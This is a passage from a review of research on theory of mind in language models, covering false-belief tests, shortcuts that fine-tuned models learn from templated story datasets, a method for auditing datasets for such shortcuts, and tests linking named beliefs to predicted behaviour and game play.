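
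What the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any of the 41 models. People's accuracy of 82.7% means that they named the original place roughly 65 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move, compared with 49 points for the best model. A story's outright statement that David watched Marta move the wine should outweigh a hint from one verb. It usually does for people, but OLMo 2 13B still named the original place in 81% of those passages.

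This resembles Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's explanation of why children fail true-belief tasks. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems in the true belief task?* (Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy, 2022) suggests that children recover as they become more aware of how people use language in context. If models followed the same course, their accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" would fall and then recover as they grew.

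The OLMo 2 scores do have roughly that shape, going from 75% to 69%, 19% and then 35% as the models get larger. I would not conclude much from four models, especially since post-training lowered the largest one's true-belief scores again.

The parallel with children is also loose. A child has to guess why an adult is asking such an easy question, whereas the models only had to complete a sentence. When Trott and colleagues rephrased the task as a question for the instruction-trained models, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

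The ordinary meaning of "thinks" can explain why a model would say Marta thinks the object is in the garage, because "Marta thinks" hints at a mistake just as "David thinks" does. It can't explain why that answer became more likely when David had missed the move, because even a reader who takes "thinks" to imply a mistake has no reason to let David's absence affect what Marta believes. That part of the error looks more like the model failing to keep the two characters' beliefs separate, or following a familiar plot in which someone has to be wrong.

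Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the verb and the familiar plot interact with belief reasoning, sometimes helping it and sometimes hindering it, and they do not conclude that the models lack such reasoning. The 32B model fits that description fairly well, because it responds to what the character saw, which a model using only the verb would not do. Rivière and colleagues are more doubtful and suggest that the 13B model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about beliefs.

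It is also unclear where the models learned the bias. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the 192 passages, but the passages closely resemble the Sally and Anne story. If the general meaning of "thinks" causes the bias, verbs such as "believes" and "assumes" should have a similar effect, even in stories that look nothing like a psychology test. If the models learned it from published false-belief tasks, a model trained without those tasks should show much less of it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose trying other verbs and training without the classic stories, though the second would require pretraining a new model.

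## Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning on generated stories

When a model's training data includes much of the internet, researchers struggle to find out where it learned a habit, such as its response to "thinks". Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, makes this easier because researchers choose the examples. They usually need thousands of stories, so they have a program fill in templates with names, objects and containers. A model trained on these stories may learn to track beliefs, but it may also learn a rule that works only because the program builds every story the same way.

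### Rules that solved the first generated stories

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early program of this kind. It produced true-belief stories, false-belief stories and second-order false-belief stories, in which one character is wrong about what another believes. In a second-order story, for example, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry and leaves too, and then Sally comes back and sees the milk. Anne still thinks that Sally will look in the fridge. The best of the small neural networks trained on these stories answered every question correctly in the easier version of the test. Inserting irrelevant sentences at random lowered accuracy to between 88% and 96%.

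A year later, Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, solved the same test with a few lines of code that ignored the characters. For a question about where someone will look, the code checks whether the word "exited" appears after the sentence that gives the object's first location. If it does, the code answers with the last location mentioned before the final "exited". Otherwise, it answers with the last location in the story. This works in the false-belief story because Sally is the only person who leaves before the move. If a third character left instead, while Sally stayed and watched, the code would still wrongly answer "fridge".

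Le and colleagues built a dataset, ToMi, to make such rules fail. Its program shuffles the order of actions, adds bystanders and irrelevant remarks, and uses one generator for every type of story. They also proposed asking six questions about each story and giving credit only if all six answers are right. The old rules still gave the correct answer to 77.5% of individual questions, but all six answers were right for only 36.5% of stories.

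ToMi's stories still followed a template, however. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it reached 98.5% on the ToMi test. They then changed the structure of the stories without adding any new kinds of action. The model scored 51% when two stories were joined (37% without fine-tuning), 68% when a third character took part (39% without), and 32% when the object moved between four containers (57% without). Some of what it learned from ToMi therefore carried over to the first two structures, but fine-tuning made it much worse on the third.

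Some of ToMi's recorded answers are also doubtful. In one template, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and then Oliver moves an object from a basket to another container. The recorded answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people gave that answer, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry, probably because they assumed the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple.

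### Small models that master fourth-order beliefs

Two later datasets became popular for fine-tuning. Hi-ToM, from 2023, has five characters and asks about beliefs up to the fourth order, such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. ExploreToM, from 2024, uses a program to search through sequences of actions for stories that existing models get wrong. A language model can then rewrite these stories in more natural prose.

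Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions from the two datasets, none of them fourth-order. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering and rewards it when the answer is right. The table gives accuracy on new fourth-order questions, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

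| Model | Before training | After reinforcement fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | – | – |

After training, the smallest model beat GPT-4o by about 40 points on questions that many people would need pen and paper to answer. Reinforcement learning made the models with up to 3 billion parameters write much less. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%, and it often repeated its final answer instead of reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

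They conclude that models can solve these tests without explicit, human-like reasoning about mental states. They are right about written reasoning, but a model could still track beliefs internally. The short responses alone can't show whether the small models did this.

The 7B models kept writing longer explanations. When Lu and colleagues gave one 7B model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% with the concluding sentence removed. They interpret this as a sign that the 7B model had learned a reusable way to track beliefs. But an explanation that follows a shortcut, such as noting where the tangerine was when Oliver left, would reveal the answer just as well.

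Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on different parts of Hi-ToM to look more closely at how accuracy depends on the order of the belief.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
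| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

A model that had learned to reason about nested beliefs should do worst on fourth-order questions. The model trained on the first three orders did best on them, although it had never seen one before. The model trained only on fourth-order questions lost 31 points on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam infer that the models were exploiting a pattern in the templates, but do not identify the pattern.

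A simplified story shows how a pattern could have this effect. Five people are in a room with an object and leave one at a time, and some of them move the object before they go. A model could follow the rule of always answering with the object's location when the first person left. That person knows nothing about later moves, and the others know that, so the rule is right whenever the question names that person anywhere in the chain of beliefs. If each question names different people at random, the first to leave appears in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order questions, and the rule gets at least those percentages right.

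The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%. These scores follow the same pattern but are somewhat higher, as one would expect if some people leave without moving anything. Real Hi-ToM stories are more complicated, sometimes with several rounds of entering and leaving, so this fit doesn't establish that the model used the rule. It does show that questions can become easier to answer with a rule even as they become harder for a reader.

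### An audit for shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found the same puzzling pattern in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. After training on Hi-ToM, their model scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. In response, they developed a way to audit a dataset for shortcuts before training.

In the first part, a language model reads a small sample of questions with their answers and suggests rules that might predict the answers. The researchers turn each rule into code and run it on other questions from the dataset. Let *A*(*h*) be the share of these that rule *h* answers correctly, *K* the number of answer options, and *M* the share that one would get right by always giving the most common answer. The audit flags the dataset if, for any rule,

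*A*(*h*) − max(1/*K*, *M*) ≥ 0.2,

and the improvement is statistically significant. Subtracting the better of chance and majority guessing matters because a rule with 80% accuracy is no discovery if 80% of the answers are "yes".

The second part looks for cues in the wording of the answer options. Let *Z* be a feature of an option, such as its length or how many words it shares with the story, and let *Y* be whether the option is correct. The mutual information between them is

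*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*) log [*p*(*z*, *y*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*y*))],

which measures how much knowing the feature reduces the uncertainty about whether the option is correct. Dividing by the total uncertainty, the entropy of *Y*, gives a score between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues average this score over all the features and flag the dataset at 0.15.

If every question has two options and the longer one is correct 75% of the time, the score for length is about 0.19, which is above the threshold. If the longer option is correct 70% of the time, the score is 0.12. However, averaging can hide a strong cue. If the audit also included a second feature that carried no information, the average in the 75% case would be about 0.09 and the dataset would pass this part. The first part should still catch the cue if the language model suggests the rule "choose the longer option".

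The audit flagged four of the eight datasets that Zhong and colleagues examined.

| Dataset | Rules that predict the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost character leaves | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the relevant extract; reject an option containing "does not provide" | 86% where the rules apply |
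| ToMi | Name the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% |

The outermost character is the one whose belief contains all the other beliefs, such as Oliver in the tangerine question. ExploreToM searched for stories that models get wrong, which makes its result notable. A story can evidently be hard for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on such stories and still have an answer that a simple rule predicts.

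The evidence against ToMi is weaker. Its two rules work only on the control questions, which ask where the object is now and where it was at the start. Naming the last container is the right way to answer the first of these, so it isn't evidence of a shortcut on belief questions. Passing the audit's threshold doesn't show that a rule is a shortcut, because a short program that correctly tracked who saw what would also beat guessing by 0.2. Someone has to judge whether each rule bypasses beliefs.

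The rule for Hi-ToM also needs more detail. If Chloe leaves before Oliver and the object moves in between, what Oliver thinks Chloe believes depends on when Chloe left, which the rule doesn't take into account. Yet Zhong and colleagues report that it gets 99% of third- and fourth-order questions right. That score must depend on how the dataset chooses its characters or on details missing from their one-line description. In the tangerine story, for instance, Oliver leaves three times. The rule gives the recorded answer, the blue pantry, if it uses his first or second exit, but a red drawer if it uses his last.

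*Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models and found that fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine would exploit. None of those that did found that models outperformed people.

### Training on ExploreToM and testing elsewhere

To see what models learn from a dataset with shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They used supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of reinforcement fine-tuning, one with written reasoning before the answer and one without. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

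| Training on ExploreToM | Score on ExploreToM | Score on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

The choice of training method made almost no difference, since each method raised the score on ExploreToM by more than 30 points and lowered the score on Hi-ToM by 8 to 10. The 3B model's Hi-ToM score also fell, but it did about as well on ExploreToM as the 7B model, which fits the idea that learning a simple rule doesn't take a large model. Zhong and colleagues used language models to rate the logical consistency of the written reasoning, and the rating fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after it.

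Hi-ToM is itself one of the flagged datasets, so a high score in this experiment would not have shown that the model tracks beliefs. The model might have used the Hi-ToM shortcut instead. A low score is more informative because the recorded answers follow from what the characters believe. A model that had learned a general way of tracking beliefs from ExploreToM should have done well, unless Hi-ToM's long stories and 15 answer options made the questions too hard.

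The fall from 43.6% is harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues think training harmed the model's ability to generalise. But part of the untrained model's score may have come from Hi-ToM's own shortcut. If so, training may have replaced one surface rule with another without damaging any ability to track beliefs.

*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), the paper that introduced ExploreToM, reported a rise instead of a fall for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on ExploreToM, Llama's score rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 68% to 95% on ToMi. A rise means least on these two test sets, since both appear on Zhong and colleagues' list. The gains were smaller on BigToM, where the score rose from 75% to 81%, and on OpenToM, where a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.39 to 0.46. The score on FANToM stayed close to zero.

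OpenToM, a set of longer stories that passed the audit, is a better test of transfer than Hi-ToM. Sarangi and Salam took the same Qwen model as Zhong and colleagues and trained it on ExploreToM. Its score on ExploreToM rose from 57.5% to 85.1%, and its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44.4% to 37.1%, much as in the later study. Its score on OpenToM barely changed, from 59.2% to 60.0%. They also trained the model on every other combination of ExploreToM, Hi-ToM and FANToM, and its score on OpenToM stayed between 57% and 62%. So training on these datasets made little difference on stories without a known shortcut.

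The model's gains didn't carry over even to a new type of question about the same material. Training on FANToM raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs from 27% to 91.5%. But when asked to list which characters knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43.0% before training. A model that had worked out what each person in the conversation knew should have improved at least a little on the lists, even though they are a harder format and a model that has practised only one-word answers may be bad at them for that reason alone.

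### Training on stories that passed the audit

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the four datasets without flags, where the results depended on the training method. The table gives their main results for the 7B model on OpenToM and on ToMATO, which asks about the beliefs, desires and feelings of people in conversations. In the table, "reinforcement" means the version with written reasoning.

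| Training and test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Trained on OpenToM's first-order questions, tested on its second-order ones | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Trained on OpenToM, tested on ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| Trained on OpenToM, tested on ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Trained on OpenToM, tested on altered OpenToM stories | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |

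When Zhong and colleagues trained on all of OpenToM, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reached 95% on first-order questions. Reinforcement learning's six-point advantage came from second-order questions and questions about a character's attitude to an event. In transfer to ToMATO, reinforcement learning improved on the untrained model by only about three points, while supervised fine-tuning made the model 11 points worse.

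The altered stories provide the strongest evidence. GPT-5 made a minimal change to each story, such as turning "like" into "dislike", so that the correct answer flipped. Many of these edits change what a character wants rather than what they believe, so they are similar to belief-changing edits but not the same.

The natural way to compare the two methods would be strict scoring, which counts a pair as right only if the model gets both the original story and its altered version right. Zhong and colleagues don't report this score, but limits on it can be worked out from their figures. If a model gets a share *a* of the original stories right and a share *b* of the altered ones, its share of pairs right is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. On OpenToM, this puts the reinforcement-trained model between 70% and 81% and the supervised one between 49% and 66%, so the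 reinforcement-trained model scores higher even in the least favourable case. It also scores higher on ToMATO, though only just, with at least 75% against at most 74%.

This result also helps explain why Lu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning worked as well as reinforcement learning or better. They compared the methods on datasets where a shortcut was enough, so careful reasoning could add little. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the two methods also performed almost equally when Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM.

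It is less clear that reinforcement caused the improvement. The model trained by reinforcement wrote out its reasoning during the test, while the supervised one had learned to answer immediately. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement without written reasoning, the model scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below the supervised one. Written reasoning therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training method, which fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped on altered stories. The missing comparison is a supervised model trained on worked examples of good reasoning. Zhong and colleagues left it out because someone would have had to produce those examples, which would have given that model more help than the others got.

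Passing the audit also doesn't prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. The audit can catch only rules that a language model proposes, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some may have escaped it. Their model still made mistakes that a belief tracker shouldn't make. In about half of its genuine errors, it lost track of which person or object the question was about, for example by treating a question about what one character thinks another believes as a question about a single belief.

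### Learning a rule that no training text contains

In all of these datasets, each story contains what the model needs to answer. In everyday life, people also have to work out unwritten rules of behaviour, often by watching how others react. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, with an errand to complete. The community follows a hidden norm, such as avoiding a marked zone or queueing in a zigzag, and anyone who breaks it gets a visible red mark. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't recall the proper behaviour from its training data.

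The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and must then complete new errands without breaking it. On a familiar layout, Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when told the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm, not following it.

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the ability to a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which were variants of the same four general types. The training tasks included picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, and judging whether someone else's action broke the norm. The model got better at these tasks, but little of the improvement carried over to the full test.

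| Training task | Completed the errand without breaking the norm | Share of goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the norm | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging others' actions | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing and judging | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7%, corresponds to about 7 of 51 episodes, so the ranking of the training tasks is uncertain. The untrained model reached fewer than a quarter of its goals even when breaking the norm didn't count against it, so the low scores aren't all due to the norms. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

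Li and colleagues found a more specific failure that is harder to explain by the model's general weakness. They tracked the model's stated belief about the norm as it gathered evidence, and even after training, the model hardly ever improved that belief after watching what others did. The stronger models also learned mostly from their own penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a wrong belief while other characters made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted it, and changed its mind only when it received a penalty itself. Most people who took the same test said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

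## Naming a belief and acting on it

Most of the alterations described so far change the story, but researchers can also keep the story and change the question. If a model works out what a character believes, it should use that belief to answer questions about what she thinks, what she will do next and whether she acted sensibly. In the earlier notation, *b*(*s*) stays the same and only *g*, the step from the belief to the answer, differs. A model that names the belief correctly but predicts behaviour that doesn't fit it has either failed at that step or never used the belief.

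### Three questions about a can of Pringles

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks models three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The right answers are that she isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to supply the fact that shoppers can't see inside a closed can.

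Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about ten kinds of situation, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods. The researchers kept only the stories that all three human checkers judged valid. The researchers then tested 21 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from August 2025. Guessing would get half the questions of each type right.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
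|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The very low scores are the most informative. Llama 3.1 405B called the character's choice unreasonable in nine stories out of ten, far more often than random guessing would. It was evidently judging Mary's choice by the mould mentioned in the story, which she didn't know about. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in its written reasoning about Emily, who is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It predicted that her neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, on the grounds that the neighbour's main concern would be safety.

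The high scores for awareness are harder to interpret. Every character in the set is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out true-belief stories, arguing that a model could answer those correctly from the facts alone. That is true of a true-belief story on its own, but not of one paired with a matching false-belief story. The other two questions also have constant answers, since the right prediction is always the unsuspecting action and the right judgement is always "reasonable". Part of the difference in scores between the questions may therefore come from models' default answers. Models may tend to answer "no" when asked about awareness and "unreasonable" when asked about buying mouldy food.

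Rewording the judgement question did not help the three models on which Gu and colleagues tried it, and none scored above 30% with any wording. Three large models judged behaviour somewhat better when the story involved a misleading container, as in the Smarties test, though their scores were still low. The researchers suspect that these stories helped because they resemble ones in the training data.

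### What a reminder can show

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger gap in a smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's state of mind in 99.4% of the stories but predicted the behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. The paper suggests that the model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction (missing capacity), or may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it under ordinary questioning (unused competence).

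The researchers compared various kinds of help for the models. One was a reminder, introduced earlier by Gu and colleagues, in which the prompt repeats the awareness question and the model's own answer before asking about the behaviour. Another was a solved behaviour question about a different story of the same kind. They also combined the reminder with brief training on the solved question, resetting the model afterwards. Each cell in the table gives the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

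| Help given | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% / 26.2% | 50.7% / 74.0% | 69.6% / 3.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% / 34.0% | 62.0% / 85.4% | 74.8% / 17.6% |
| One solved example | 66.0% / 14.0% | 60.5% / 45.4% | 73.4% / 26.8% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% / 33.7% | 66.4% / 86.4% | 77.3% / 18.7% |

Two hypotheses could explain Llama's rise from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model may already have had the competence without using it, since the reminder contains only what the model had already said. Or the model may be unable to notice unprompted that Mary's awareness matters to the next question, in which case the reminder supplied that hard step. Pi and colleagues' experiment with the transparent container was ambiguous in the same way, although there the researchers supplied the missing inference and here the model produced it.

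Failure to improve isn't conclusive either, because another kind of help might have worked. On Hi-ToM's nested-belief questions, Qwen scored 40.7% both before and after brief training, but 60.6% when the prompt included solved examples.

The solved examples may also simply teach the model to prefer answers in which the person suspects nothing, since that is the right behaviour in every story. This would explain why Llama and Qwen got better at predicting behaviour and worse at judging it. If the example had led them to take Mary's ignorance into account, their judgements should have improved too. GPT-oss did improve on both, and its judgement score reached 42.2% when the example came from a different kind of story, but the researchers acknowledge that this test doesn't rule out a learned preference for certain answers.

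The size of the gap also depends on how researchers obtain the answers. Gu and colleagues had the models write an answer, whereas the 2026 study multiplied the probabilities of the words in each option, a method that tends to favour short options. On the same stories, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgement in the first study and 74.0% in the second, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. Differences in prompts or model versions may have contributed, but changes this large make it risky to treat a single score as a measure of what a small model can do.

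Among larger models, reminders helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet most, raising its score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. With reminders, GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to think step by step helped less, and Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all stayed below 40% on judgement.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

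Choosing between two options on Mary's behalf is still answering a question. In a game, a model has to make choices of its own, and its score depends on how well they suit the other player. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the term *literal theory of mind* for the ability to predict what others will do, and *functional theory of mind* for the ability to adapt to them. They measure the first by how often a model predicts its partner's move. For the second they use regret, the reward a model misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

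Δ = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ),

where *r*\*ₜ is the reward that the best response would earn in round *t* and *r*ₜ is what the model earned.

The main experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every time, while choosing at random gives an average regret of 1 point per round.

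| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly all of its partner's moves but played about as badly as a random player. Mixtral did better but still lost half a point per round. When the prompt asked for its move as a question, Mixtral's regret was 0.88, and adding a prediction that was right 92% of the time helped only a little, lowering it to 0.64. Even when the researchers told a later model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, its regret was 0.24, about three times that of the simple program.

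These predictions may not count as theory of mind, however. After fifty rounds of "rock", any system that continues text will write "rock" again. Riemer and colleagues got the 96.7% by having Mixtral continue the record of the game. When they asked it directly for the next move, it predicted 59.6% of the moves correctly, and when it reasoned step by step it got 33.5%, no better than guessing. Mixtral may only have been continuing the pattern, in which case the experiment doesn't show that it understood its partner and failed to act on that understanding.

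Low regret doesn't require theory of mind either, since the simple program did well by learning which moves worked. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require a model of the partner's mind. That definition is reasonable if the aim is a useful assistant, but it makes regret weak evidence about whether a model represents beliefs. The reasoning model in the last row played almost perfectly while predicting badly, perhaps because it too found a winning move and kept playing it. Against partners who responded to its moves, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.91.

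### Opponents that reason to different depths

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied how people and language models play rock, paper, scissors against three computer opponents. They wrote several possible strategies as mathematical models and tested which best fit each player's choices. The level-0 opponent doesn't reason about the other player, the level-1 opponent predicts the player's next move, and the level-2 opponent also allows for the player making predictions about it. The best reply is to reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent. A player who reasons two levels deeper can lose by countering a move the opponent never considered.

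GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. It was the only player to do better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek's ordinary model did much worse. The researchers fitted a model that estimates, round by round, which level the player thinks the opponent is on. Whatever the opponent's level, GPT-5's choices mostly matched those of a player reasoning one level above it. People clearly managed this only against the simplest opponent.

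This is better evidence than a score alone, because strategies that learn only from rewards fitted the same choices less well. There are three reasons for caution. The analysis of levels left out the 45% of rounds in which no estimate was clear enough. A different model, also based on reasoning about the opponent, fitted GPT-5 best once the comparison accounted for complexity. And players who matched their opponent's level more often did not score significantly higher.

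Sohail and colleagues also used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The language model played the employee for 150 rounds. DeepSeek's ordinary model shirked almost 99% of the time and earned 18.0 points per round, but it earned 25.1 when it had to predict the employer's choice first. Its predictions were no better than chance, so accurate prediction can't explain the gain. The extra step probably helped because the model stopped shirking almost every round, a pattern the employer could easily exploit. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this prompt, although its predictions were worse than chance.

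### Tell, ask or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the right move depends more directly on who believes what. The player and B are on one team, and C and D are on the other. They start in a room with containers that nobody can see into. Anyone in the room notices every change, while anyone outside notices only who enters and leaves. At the end, the player learns who will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that person's team a point. Before that person answers, the player can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing.

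In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and B will have to say what is in the bag. The player should tell B about the ball, which uses half a point but gains one. If nobody had touched the bag, or if someone had put the apple back, B would be right anyway and telling B would waste half a point.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, ten times each. Ten people played each scenario once and did well on all the tasks. They came from online groups interested in AI alignment, so they were probably better than average. Ackerman uses their results only to show that the game is clear and playable. In each task, always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

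Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without written reasoning, and that recent models matched people at modelling others. The detailed scores are less clear-cut. In the table below, the first two columns of figures cover scenarios where the teammate will have to answer, and the last covers scenarios where the player will have to.

| Model, without written reasoning | Teammate is inside, or outside with a false belief | Teammate is outside, with a true or a false belief | Player does or doesn't know |
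|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o, from May 2024, was far above chance on the first task. But a simple rule solves that task completely: tell the teammate if they are outside the room, and otherwise pass. On the second task, the teammate is always outside, so following the rule means always telling, which scores 50%. Four of these five models have roughly the scores that the rule would produce. The rule closely resembles perceptual access reasoning, which assumes that anyone who can't see must be wrong. Only GPT-5.2 reliably distinguished a teammate who was mistaken from one who was away but still right.

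Written reasoning removed most of these errors, and the best models became nearly perfect. In one scenario, B watched an orange go into the bag and then left. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to act at once, it told B about the orange. With reasoning, it worked out that B already knew, so it passed.

In a follow-up, Ackerman asked six models directly what B believed, and they were right 99.7% of the time. The average on the second task was about 64%. This gap doesn't show that models failed to act on the same beliefs they could name, because he scored the direct question only on scenarios where B's belief was false, and the models' typical mistake was to tell B something when B's belief was true.

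A second follow-up replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. Seven of the more capable models then averaged 97.4% on the second task, so they could choose the right action once they had the beliefs, but had trouble getting usable beliefs from the story. Seven weaker models improved only from 43% to 50% on average. This suggests that some models may lack the capacity, while others may have it but not use it.

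### More events or more changes of belief

A model could still reach the right action by following some rule about wording or position, so Ackerman made the scenarios harder in two ways. One set added irrelevant events that didn't change what the players knew or believed. The other added changes in what the players knew or believed but kept the number of events the same. For example, objects might move so that an absent teammate's belief became false and then true again. Among models that did well without written reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, but extra changes in knowledge and belief lowered scores.

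A system that keeps a record of B's belief should become less accurate as the number of necessary updates grows, but irrelevant events should do little harm because they require no update. If it makes each update correctly 95% of the time, and a single error is enough to spoil the answer, it will be right 95% of the time after one update and about 86% after three. A model that merely has trouble with long texts should do worse when either updates or irrelevant events are added. A model that follows the rule about who is outside the room would be unaffected by either, since the rule depends only on where B ends up.

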